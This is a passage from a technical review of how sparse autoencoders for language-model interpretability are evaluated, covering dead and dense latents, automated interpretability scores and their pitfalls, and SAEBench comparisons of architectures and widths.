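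This result makes the harm from SAE errors less mysterious, but it doesn't reduce that harm. The errors do about as much damage as realistic disturbances of the same size, and random noise was too mild a comparison. Gurnee also found that the damage varied widely from token to token, which an average doesn't show. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as random noise, while many others did far more.

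### Why the average misses rare concepts

Suppose that an SAE completely loses a concept that matters on 1 token in 100,000, and that this costs the model 2 nats each time. Two nats is a severe failure, because it means that the probability of the correct token falls to about a seventh of what it was. But the average loss rises by only

2 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00002 nats

In the earlier example, this would lower loss recovered by about 0.0002 percentage points. The SAE would have to lose 10,000 concepts like this one, each on different tokens, to account for the full rise of 0.2.

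This effect would also be too small to detect above sampling noise. Lieberum and colleagues measured loss on about 2.1 million tokens, and such a concept would matter on about 21 of them. If the rise in loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of half a nat, the choice of test passages alone would typically shift the average by about 0.0003 nats, even if tokens vary independently. That is around 17 times the effect of losing the concept.

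Rare concepts are also the ones SAEs are most likely to miss. Shi and colleagues note that when some artificial features were much more common than others, the features SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. Many concepts that matter for safety, such as a request for help making a weapon, are presumably rare in ordinary text.

Even a common concept can have little effect on next-word prediction. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the original Gemma 2 9B to replies from the version trained for chat. These SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but they compared less well on the share of variance left unexplained. The researchers speculate that chat training adds some features that barely affect next-word prediction. If so, the missing features increased the reconstruction error but had little effect on the loss.

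Someone who cares about a particular concept can measure the rise in loss on just the tokens where that concept matters, since an increase of 2 nats would be obvious there. If the concept has little effect on the next word, it is better to train one linear probe on the reconstructed activations and another on the originals, then compare their accuracy.

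## What do dead latents and firing rates show?

A high share of dead latents shows that an SAE is effectively narrower than its stated width. A low share is little evidence that the SAE is useful, because even an untrained SAE can have almost no dead latents. The share also depends on how much text researchers check before they call a latent dead.

### Choosing a cutoff

A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which its value is above zero. The firing rates of all the latents add up to L0, so at a fixed L0 a wider SAE has a lower average rate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest has about 34 million latents, and fewer than 300 fire on a typical token, so its average latent fires on fewer than one token in 110,000. At rates this low, a finite sample can't fully separate latents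 that never fire from latents that haven't fired yet.

Researchers define dead latents differently. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, check whether a latent fires on 100,000 held-out examples. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if its firing rate is below one in a million.

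Suppose that 80% of an SAE's latents fire once per 1,000 tokens, 10% once per 200,000, 5% once per 2 million, and the last 5% never. If firings are independent, a latent with firing rate p stays silent through N tokens with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). Treating each example as one token, the same SAE gets three different scores:

| Rule for "dead" | Share of dead latents |
|---|---|
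| No firing on 100,000 examples | 16% |
| Firing rate below one in a million | 10% |
| No firing in 10 million tokens | 5% |

The choice matters less if few latents have rates near the cutoff. Simon and colleagues found that the dead share levelled off by about 100,000 examples, but their SAEs usually had only 8,192 latents. Gao and colleagues found that the most common firing rate falls as SAEs get wider, which puts more latents near any fixed cutoff. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of their "dead" latents still fired, but too rarely to be caught in the window they used.

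This is awkward because finding rare concepts is a main reason to build wide SAEs. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts generally require a wider SAE to have a latent for them. A latent that correctly detects something mentioned once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of counting as dead under their rule. Charts of firing frequency, which Google DeepMind published for Gemma Scope, are more useful than a single percentage because readers can apply their own cutoff.

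### How latents die

A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change to its weights usually won't make it fire. Ordinary training therefore gives it no gradient, and it stays dead unless something else in the SAE changes.

Simon and colleagues traced many deaths to the moment before training starts. Write μ for the average activation and w for a latent's encoder direction. Before any offsets have been learned, the latent's score on an activation x is

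w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose weight on that entry is −0.01 starts 10 below zero on every input, and the other entries vary too little to bring it above zero, whereas a weight of +0.01 would make it fire on every input. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also have a positive score and still never fire, because the latents most closely aligned with μ take all K places on every input.

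The severity of the problem depends on γ = ‖μ‖ ÷ ‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. If the varying part of the score is normally distributed, the share of latents that never rise above zero is Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C depends only on the number of examples checked. For the same untrained SAE with γ = 3, checking 100,000 examples gives a dead share of 8% (C = 4.26), and checking 10 million gives 4% (C = 5.20).

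A similar formula for TopK SAEs predicts that 98% of latents start out dead when γ is 15, the width is 8,192 and K is 64. That matches what Simon and colleagues saw on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, layers with higher γ tended to start with a larger share of dead latents. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for those kept out of the top K by other latents.

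Training revives some of these latents. In artificial data with γ = 20, latents that were dead because TopK selected others instead recovered within about 200,000 steps, as training made the selected latents fire less strongly. Latents stuck below zero recover only as the SAE learns to subtract μ from its input, which is much slower. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

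This explains why the same recipe left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3. It probably doesn't explain most deaths in very wide SAEs for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, though the models were small and the SAEs were narrow. They also found that a high learning rate or a heavy sparsity penalty can kill latents during training, even when all start out alive.

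### Shares at scale, and the remedies

In 2024, dead latents looked like a serious obstacle to building wider SAEs. Templeton and colleagues reported these shares for Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Going from 4 million to 34 million latents multiplied the width by eight but the number of live latents by only about four.

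A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues reported that only 7% of the latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, which left about 15 million alive. In their experiments on GPT-2, up to 90% of latents had died without remedies. The two laboratories used different models and architectures, so their results aren't a controlled comparison, but the GPT-4 result shows that a very wide SAE need not be mostly dead.

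Three remedies are common:

- Resampling, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2023, periodically overwrites the weights of dead latents so that they point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly.
- An auxiliary loss gives dead latents the job of rebuilding what the live ones missed. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the live latents, the dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate ê, and training adds a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss. This raises the cost of training by about 10%.
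- Initialising the encoder from the decoder makes each latent start by reading the same direction that it writes. It then fires first on activations that it can help to rebuild, which presumably gives it a better chance of surviving.

Gao and colleagues attribute their low share of dead latents mostly to the auxiliary loss and the initialisation together. The initialisation isn't always enough by itself. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs for medical search on embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers. Their encoder and decoder also started out matched, but with 64 of 9,216 latents active, 29% of the latents were still dead after training. Adding the auxiliary loss cut that share to 0.4%. Raising the number of active latents to 256 instead cut it to 4%. The share of dead latents is therefore hard to compare between SAEs with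 different L0.

The auxiliary loss does little where γ is high, because it also gives no gradient to latents stuck below zero. On the worst models that Simon and colleagues tested, at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with this loss. They got better results from centring, which means subtracting the average activation from the start so that the SAE doesn't have to learn it. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring. Centring wasn't enough for the genomic model Evo1, in which four directions hold 99% of the variance and most latents are never selected to fire. Equalising the variance across directions fixed this problem.

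### What the share does and does not predict

A high share of dead latents means wasted capacity. Training compute grows with the stated width, so an SAE with 65% dead latents uses much of its compute on units that do nothing. A high dead share may also make it unfair to compare two SAEs of the same stated width. Gao and colleagues found that having many dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse, and Simon and colleagues suggest that each surviving latent may have to cover several concepts.

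A low share of dead latents is no evidence that the latents mean anything, because nearly any direction will score highly on some input. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 0.1% of latents were dead in fully trained SAEs, compared with 0.5% when the decoder kept its random starting weights and 1% when the encoder did. Simon and colleagues found that, after centring, almost none of the latents for ESM3 were dead even before training began, when every direction was still random.

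Simon and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test on a practical task. They counted how many of 187 known protein properties had a latent that detected them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7. With 8,192 latents, centring raised the count from 73 to 127. A centred SAE with only 2,048 latents detected 100, more than the uncentred SAE with 8,192.

The revived latents probably don't explain all of the improvement. If 75% of the wider, uncentred SAE's latents were dead, as in the earlier run, it had about 2,000 live ones, roughly as many as the narrower, centred SAE, which still found 27 more properties. More may have died in this experiment, which allowed only 16 active latents. Another preprocessing method, which rescales each activation, cut the dead share on ESM3 to about 20%, yet the resulting SAE found fewer properties than the uncentred baseline.

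None of these studies varied only the share of dead latents and measured the effect on a task. They also did not test whether that share predicts success at detecting harmful requests or deception.

### Latents that fire very often

Dense latents, at the other extreme, fire on more than about 10% of tokens, and sometimes on as many as half. Researchers have often regarded them as a fault, because an SAE is supposed to describe each token with a few specific concepts, and a latent that fires on a third of tokens rarely has an obvious meaning. It also uses much more of the L0 budget than an ordinary latent. Some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to get rid of dense latents.

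In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many dense latents carry real information. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions its dense latents covered from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training didn't reduce their number. The dense latents were therefore produced by something in the model's activations.

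Some of these latents have identifiable jobs:

- In early layers, many track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph.
- Others in early layers respond to "meaningful" words such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to words like "the".
- Near the output, some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- One pair near the output closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it made the model's predictions more confident.

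A model needs information like this almost all the time, so it isn't surprising that the latents are dense.

In the middle layers, some dense latents seem to change meaning from one text to the next, so no fixed description would fit them. In one passage, one latent in a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two fired on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs like this and used a language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judgment was uncertain 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same passage, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from elsewhere.

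Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 and guessed that the pairs were a training failure in which the less frequent latent cancels the other's spurious firing. Sun and colleagues think the SAE needs two latents because the model uses both positive and negative values along the direction, but a latent's value can't be negative. Their steering results favour this view for some pairs. But they explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts.

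A high firing rate can also be misleading because it doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent in GPT-2 that fired on about 30% of tokens but had large values only on the first token of a passage. Its weak firing elsewhere looked meaningless. A user who ignored values below some threshold would see a latent that fires rarely and has a clear meaning.

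A few dense latents are normal, but a large number can mean that L0 is too high. When Gao and colleagues let 512 latents fire on each GPT-2 activation, which has only 768 entries, the SAE learned many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret. Its best single latents also did worse on 61 classification tasks than those of SAEs with a lower L0. This links the distribution of firing rates to task performance, but L0 also changed, so the dense latents may not have caused the worse results.

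## What does an automated interpretability score measure?

An automated interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent helps a language model tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. A high score is only weak evidence that the latent activates whenever the described concept is present, which is what matters to someone using the latent as a detector.

### The scoring procedure

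The version in SAEBench is typical. Karvonen and colleagues run it with the language model GPT-4o mini:

1. Sample 1,000 latents that aren't dead and record where each one fires in 2 million tokens of text.
2. For each latent, show the language model 15 passages that fire it, with the relevant tokens marked. Ten are the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong firing. The model writes a short description.
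3. Give a language-model judge the description and 14 new passages, shuffled and unmarked. Two are top passages, two come from the weighted draw, and ten are random text.
4. Ask the judge which passages fire the latent.

Score = correct answers ÷ 14

The SAE's score is the average score of its sampled latents. The passages are 21 tokens each, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses the same procedure.

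The mix of passages in the test affects what a score means. A rare latent will almost never fire on the ten random passages, so a judge that always answers "no" scores about 10 ÷ 14 = 71%. A judge that answers "yes" only to two of the four firing passages scores about 12 ÷ 14 = 86%.

Other researchers use balanced tests, on which always answering "no" scores only 50%. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested each latent on 100 texts where it fires and 100 where it doesn't, with the first group spread evenly over ten levels of firing strength. Delisle and Tan used up to 50 of each, plus a harder set of texts where the latent is silent but another latent with a similar direction fires.

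Test examples need to cover a range of activation strengths because the text that activates a latent weakly can be quite different from the text that activates it strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were more specific but missed many of the weaker activations. A test that also used only the strongest examples would not have detected these misses.

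### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

SAEBench's method is a form of detection, one of three common ways to test a description. Paulo and colleagues compared the three on cost, using 100 texts per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and on how well the scores matched human ratings of 81 descriptions:

| Method | The judge's task | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
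|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a text fires the latent anywhere | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that fire the latent | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Estimate how strongly the latent fires on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

Simulation, the oldest method, scores a description by the correlation between estimated and real firing strengths. Detection is less strict because the judge doesn't have to find the right token. Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right word but not the context in which the latent responds to it, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

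All three methods describe a latent by the texts that activate it, which doesn't suit every latent. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but activates on texts with no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6, although its effect is easy to describe.

Fuzzing matched human ratings best, but later work gives reason to distrust it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their descriptions. The site had cut most passages where a latent fired so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges.

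Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule's accuracy fell to 88% when the marks on silent passages were placed at random instead. There was no sign that the judges used this shortcut, though only a few passages could have shown it. Even so, a high fuzzing score means little unless it is compared with the score a judge could get without the description. SAEBench avoids this particular shortcut because its test passages are unmarked.

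The scores of individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew new example texts from the same collection, stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 7% on another. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection scores were much more stable when only the wording of the description changed, but fuzzing scores were still unstable.

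Averages over many latents were more stable. On the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But differences between SAE architectures were also small, and the choices of texts, describing model and wording together accounted for more of the variation than architecture did. It is therefore risky to compare average scores from papers that used different procedures, or to pick out a latent because it scored well once.

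### Two questions and a base rate

A person reading a latent's description might want to know two things:

- Does the description predict when the latent fires?
- Does the latent fire whenever the concept is present?

The score is evidence about only the first, and only for the mix of texts in the test. Texts on which the latent fires make up between 29% and 50% of the tests above, but Paulo and colleagues report that, for a typical latent, such texts make up less than 0.01% of ordinary text.

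Suppose that a judge is right 90% of the time on both halves of a balanced test, and that the latent fires on 1 text in 1,000, which is generous by that standard. On 100,000 ordinary texts, the same judge would do this:

| | Judge answers "fires" | Judge answers "silent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Latent is silent | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

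The judge marks 10,080 texts as fitting the description. Only 90 of them (0.9%) activate the latent, even though the score was 90%.

This can happen with a competent judge if the description is too broad. Suppose the latent fires only on text about insulin and the description is "medical text". If a tenth of ordinary texts are medical, the judge recognises every text the latent fires on and rejects 90% of the texts it doesn't fire on. The description then scores 95% on a test with equal numbers of each, even if the latent fires on only 1 in 100 medical texts.

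Making the test slightly larger wouldn't solve this. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of silent texts has a 37% chance of classifying 100 silent texts without an error. If it also recognises 90% of firing texts, about 8% of the ordinary texts it flags will fire the latent.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives experimental evidence of the same problem in image models. The researchers added wrong labels to correct ones and checked whether various scores fell. In tests on two layers of one model, correlation over all images fell at least 99% of the time. Correlation over a mix of top and random images, the usual mix for simulation scoring, fell only about half the time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reviews how the major SAE papers used these scores, also notes the criticism that broad descriptions can score well even when inaccurate.

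### Wrong labels

Some automatic descriptions of latents are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the single latent that best separated the two classes in each of 113 datasets. For a dataset about Italy, they found one with an AUC of 0.989, which means that a random Italian example would score higher than a random non-Italian one 98.9% of the time. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

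Kantamneni and colleagues don't give a cause, but perhaps many of the researchers in the example texts had Italian names. Anyone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed an excellent detector. The team found it only because they had labelled data, which they could have used to train a linear probe instead.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. A latent was automatically described as firing on third-person singular verbs, but it fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone who trusted this description would expect the latent to fire on a large share of English sentences.

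One way to catch such errors is to have a language model write new texts from the description, then check whether those texts activate the latent. *FADE* (2025) includes a test like this, called clarity, as one of four measures of how well a description fits. Texts written from the wrong description of the film-title latent failed this test. But when a latent fails the test, the description may be wrong, or the latent may not activate on every case it should.

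### Measuring sensitivity directly

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two explanations by leaving out the description. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it for ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, including the automatic description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

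They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly with the automated interpretability score (0.24). Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. So about 6% of these high-scoring latents would miss at least half of the cases they seem to cover.

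Some passages could have failed to fire a latent because the language model wrote poor imitations, so people compared the passages with real examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to fire a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did fire it.

Feature absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, and the standard test is badly suited to finding it. The "animal" latent in the earlier example never fires on pigs, so the test's firing passages can't include them. If 1 random text in 1,000 is about pigs, the test's ten random passages will include a pig only about 1% of the time. The latent will usually get the description "animals" and a high score.

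A latent can also be limited to one language. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent described as firing on "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but when they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 and the latent didn't fire at all on the French phrase. The description was accurate for the English examples it was based on, but the latent did not represent the concept in general.

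Other concepts in the same text may interfere too. In artificial data with known features, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some latents that fired when a feature appeared alone did not fire when a second feature was also present. Few unexpected latents fired in their place.

Making an SAE wider can improve its automated score while reducing its sensitivity. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Tian and colleagues tested SAEs from the same collection and found that average sensitivity fell with width for all seven architectures, including Matryoshka. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. A researcher who chose the width by automated score alone would tend to get latents that miss more cases.

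The effect of L0 is less clear. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues found that raising L0 made rare latents in GPT-2 less reliable under paraphrase. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different models and methods. Nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same SAEs.

Even the sensitivity figures may be too high. Tian and colleagues kept only latents with at least 15 firing examples in 2 million tokens, and dropped those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their examples. At a width of a million latents, these filters excluded 79% of them, including those that fire least often.

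### Weighting latents by how often they fire

An SAE's average score usually counts every sampled latent equally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that this hides latents that fire often but are hard to understand. They proposed weighting each latent's score s by its firing rate p:

Weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + …)

Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires estimates how interpretable the active latents are on a typical token. The weighted average can differ greatly from the unweighted one. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents and an L0 of 100. Two hundred of the latents each fire on 30% of tokens and score 0.2, while the rest fire rarely and score 0.8. The unweighted average is 0.80. But the frequent latents make up 60 of the 100 active on an average token, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

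Smith and colleagues illustrated the point with a more extreme SAE, in which almost every latent represents one particular pair of words and the few remaining latents do all the reconstruction. Its average score, with every latent weighted equally, would be excellent, even though people might be unable to interpret the latents that do the reconstruction.

They tried both averages on SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their judge estimated how strongly each passage activated a latent, and the score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations. The equal-weight average showed no clear pattern, but the weighted average showed that nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose.

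Weighting also changed how a new training method compared with others. Smith and colleagues had added a penalty to JumpReLU SAEs that discourages latents from firing on more than about 10% of tokens. In the unweighted average, JumpReLU SAEs with and without the penalty scored slightly below TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs (another architecture). In the weighted average, SAEs with the penalty tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, and beyond a certain L0 they became more interpretable as L0 rose. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

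An improvement in the weighted score doesn't prove that the penalty helps. Smith and colleagues noted that the penalty might split one obscure frequent latent into several obscure rarer ones, and that the frequent latents might have had meanings nobody had worked out. Sun and colleagues later found that many dense latents carry real information, which makes the second possibility more likely.

Weighting also makes rare latents almost irrelevant to the score. In the example above, a latent that fires on one token in a million would contribute a hundred-millionth of the total weight, so the weighted score would barely change if its description were completely wrong. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, but someone who needs a detector for a rare concept has to test the latent for that concept individually.

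## Do better standard scores go with better results on benchmark tasks?

Better standard scores go only loosely with better results on benchmark tasks. SAEs with very poor standard scores usually do badly on the tasks too. But among reasonably good SAEs, the one with the lower reconstruction error is often no better at the tasks, and is sometimes much worse. Most of the evidence comes from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues built because most researchers working on new SAE designs mainly checked whether reconstruction had improved at a given sparsity.

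### What SAEBench compares

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs with seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal (a ReLU variant whose sparsity penalty changes gradually during training). The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between roughly 20 and 1,000. Each reads the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so the training data can't explain differences in scores.

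SAEBench has eight measures. Two are standard scores (loss recovered and the automated interpretability score), and one tests the removal of dangerous biology knowledge. The other five test whether latents match concepts the researchers have labels for.

Sparse probing measures how well one, two or five latents classify a text. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks, drawn from five datasets, include recognising a text's language, a product review's sentiment or a person's profession. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the score is accuracy on the test texts.

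The absorption measure uses the first letters of words. A linear probe on the raw activations supplies a direction for, say, "starts with S". The researchers then find the main latents for that letter and check how much of this direction they contribute on each word. If they contribute less than the activation contains and other latents make up for it, the word's absorption score is

(contribution of the other latents) ÷ (contribution of the other latents + contribution of the main latents)

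If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the score is 0.75. Words without absorption score 0. The SAE's score is the average over the words the probe classified correctly.

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. The researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and put the result back into the model. Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

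Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it relies partly on gender. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of a probe trained on profession alone − accuracy before)

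If removal raises accuracy from 65% to 74%, and the probe trained on profession alone reaches 95%, the score is (74 − 65) ÷ (95 − 65) = 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to datasets with several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. Researchers train a probe for each class, set the latents most relevant to one class to zero, and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the drop for the intended class minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the others' by 3, that class contributes 0.12 to the score.

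SCR and TPP are meant to be stricter than RAVEL. Pushing a few latents hard can change a model's answer even if the concept is spread over many more, but setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the researchers have found every latent that carries it. However, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found SCR and TPP too unreliable for evaluating SAEs, so rankings based on them deserve less weight.

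### Rankings of the architectures

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case in which the standard scores point the wrong way. They came fifth of seven on loss recovered at a low L0. But when L0 was between 40 and 200 and the width was 65,000, they did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and were best or close to it on sparse probing. Bussmann and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, give figures for an L0 of 40:

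| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Choosing by explained variance would favor BatchTopK, which scores two points higher than Matryoshka SAEs but has nearly ten times as much absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to prevent absorption, so this comparison is unusually favorable to them. RAVEL is better evidence of a general advantage because it tests facts about cities and Nobel laureates rather than spelling.

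Bussmann and colleagues also tested variations of the Matryoshka design. The standard version gives equal weight to the reconstructions from each of its five nested dictionaries. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight improved the model's loss to about the level of BatchTopK, but made absorption and SCR worse. Cutting the number of dictionaries from five to three had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but seriously worsened loss recovered and the automated interpretability score. Within this design, then, changes that improved the loss made the autoencoder worse at separating concepts. These tests used 200 million training tokens. With more training and a larger L0 or width, the standard version roughly matched BatchTopK on loss, though it still explained slightly less variance.

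Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others above an L0 of 200, and their lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

For ReLU SAEs, the standard score and the benchmark tasks mostly agree. These SAEs were worst on loss recovered, and every other architecture also beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But at a width of 65,000 and an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs were the best at sparse probing with one latent, which is the measure closest to what someone wants from a ready-made detector. Their lead may not mean much, since sparse probing scores differed little between architectures.

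In the December 2024 beta release, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a hidden drawback of the newer designs. A few months later, after they had improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. They now think the early result came from the large number of dead latents in the first set of SAEs. A latent that never fires can't fire in place of another, so a defect that one standard score measures would have improved the score on a benchmark task.

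The remaining architectures, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal, were proposed mainly to improve reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues report that they are often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench. When they do differ, their ranking can depend on the measure. For example, Gated SAEs beat P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered, but P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption.

Artificial data with known features show the same disagreement. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations built from 16,384 features. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little variance, but their latents best matched the true features, both in direction and in the inputs on which they fired.

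Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite result. They select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before selecting the next, which lets them fit an activation closely. Because features in superposition interfere, an activation contains small accidental components along the directions of absent features. The SAEs lowered their error by exploiting this interference, without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that on real language models, too, these SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.

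Some papers still offer reconstruction as the main evidence for a new SAE design. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed firing rule with one that the SAE learns, starting in part from SAEBench's own SAEs. At the same L0, this improved reconstruction error and loss recovered on three language models. Yin and colleagues used sparse probing only as a check, and concluded that the gains did not reduce accuracy. That is reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the new SAEs are more useful.

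### Width

Widening an SAE improves some scores and worsens others. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every architecture. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, it might replace a latent for punctuation with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each is easy to describe, so the automated score rises, but no single latent now represents punctuation. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when researchers doubled an SAE's width, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE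 represented new concepts.

They also measured how much an SAE's latents overlap by training a second, smaller SAE on the latents' directions. The more the directions overlap, the better the second SAE can reconstruct them. At the largest width, it explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK latents and 42% for Matryoshka latents. The overlap grew with width for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka, which fits the splitting explanation.

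The decline has two more mundane possible explanations. The first is that SCR sets a fixed number of latents to zero, usually 20, which is a smaller share of a wide SAE than of a narrow one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with between 5 and 500 latents, and most architectures still got worse with width. The second is that wide SAEs were undertrained, because SAEs of every width were trained on the same amount of text. Undertraining probably isn't the main cause of the absorption, because absorption increased with training in the beta results.

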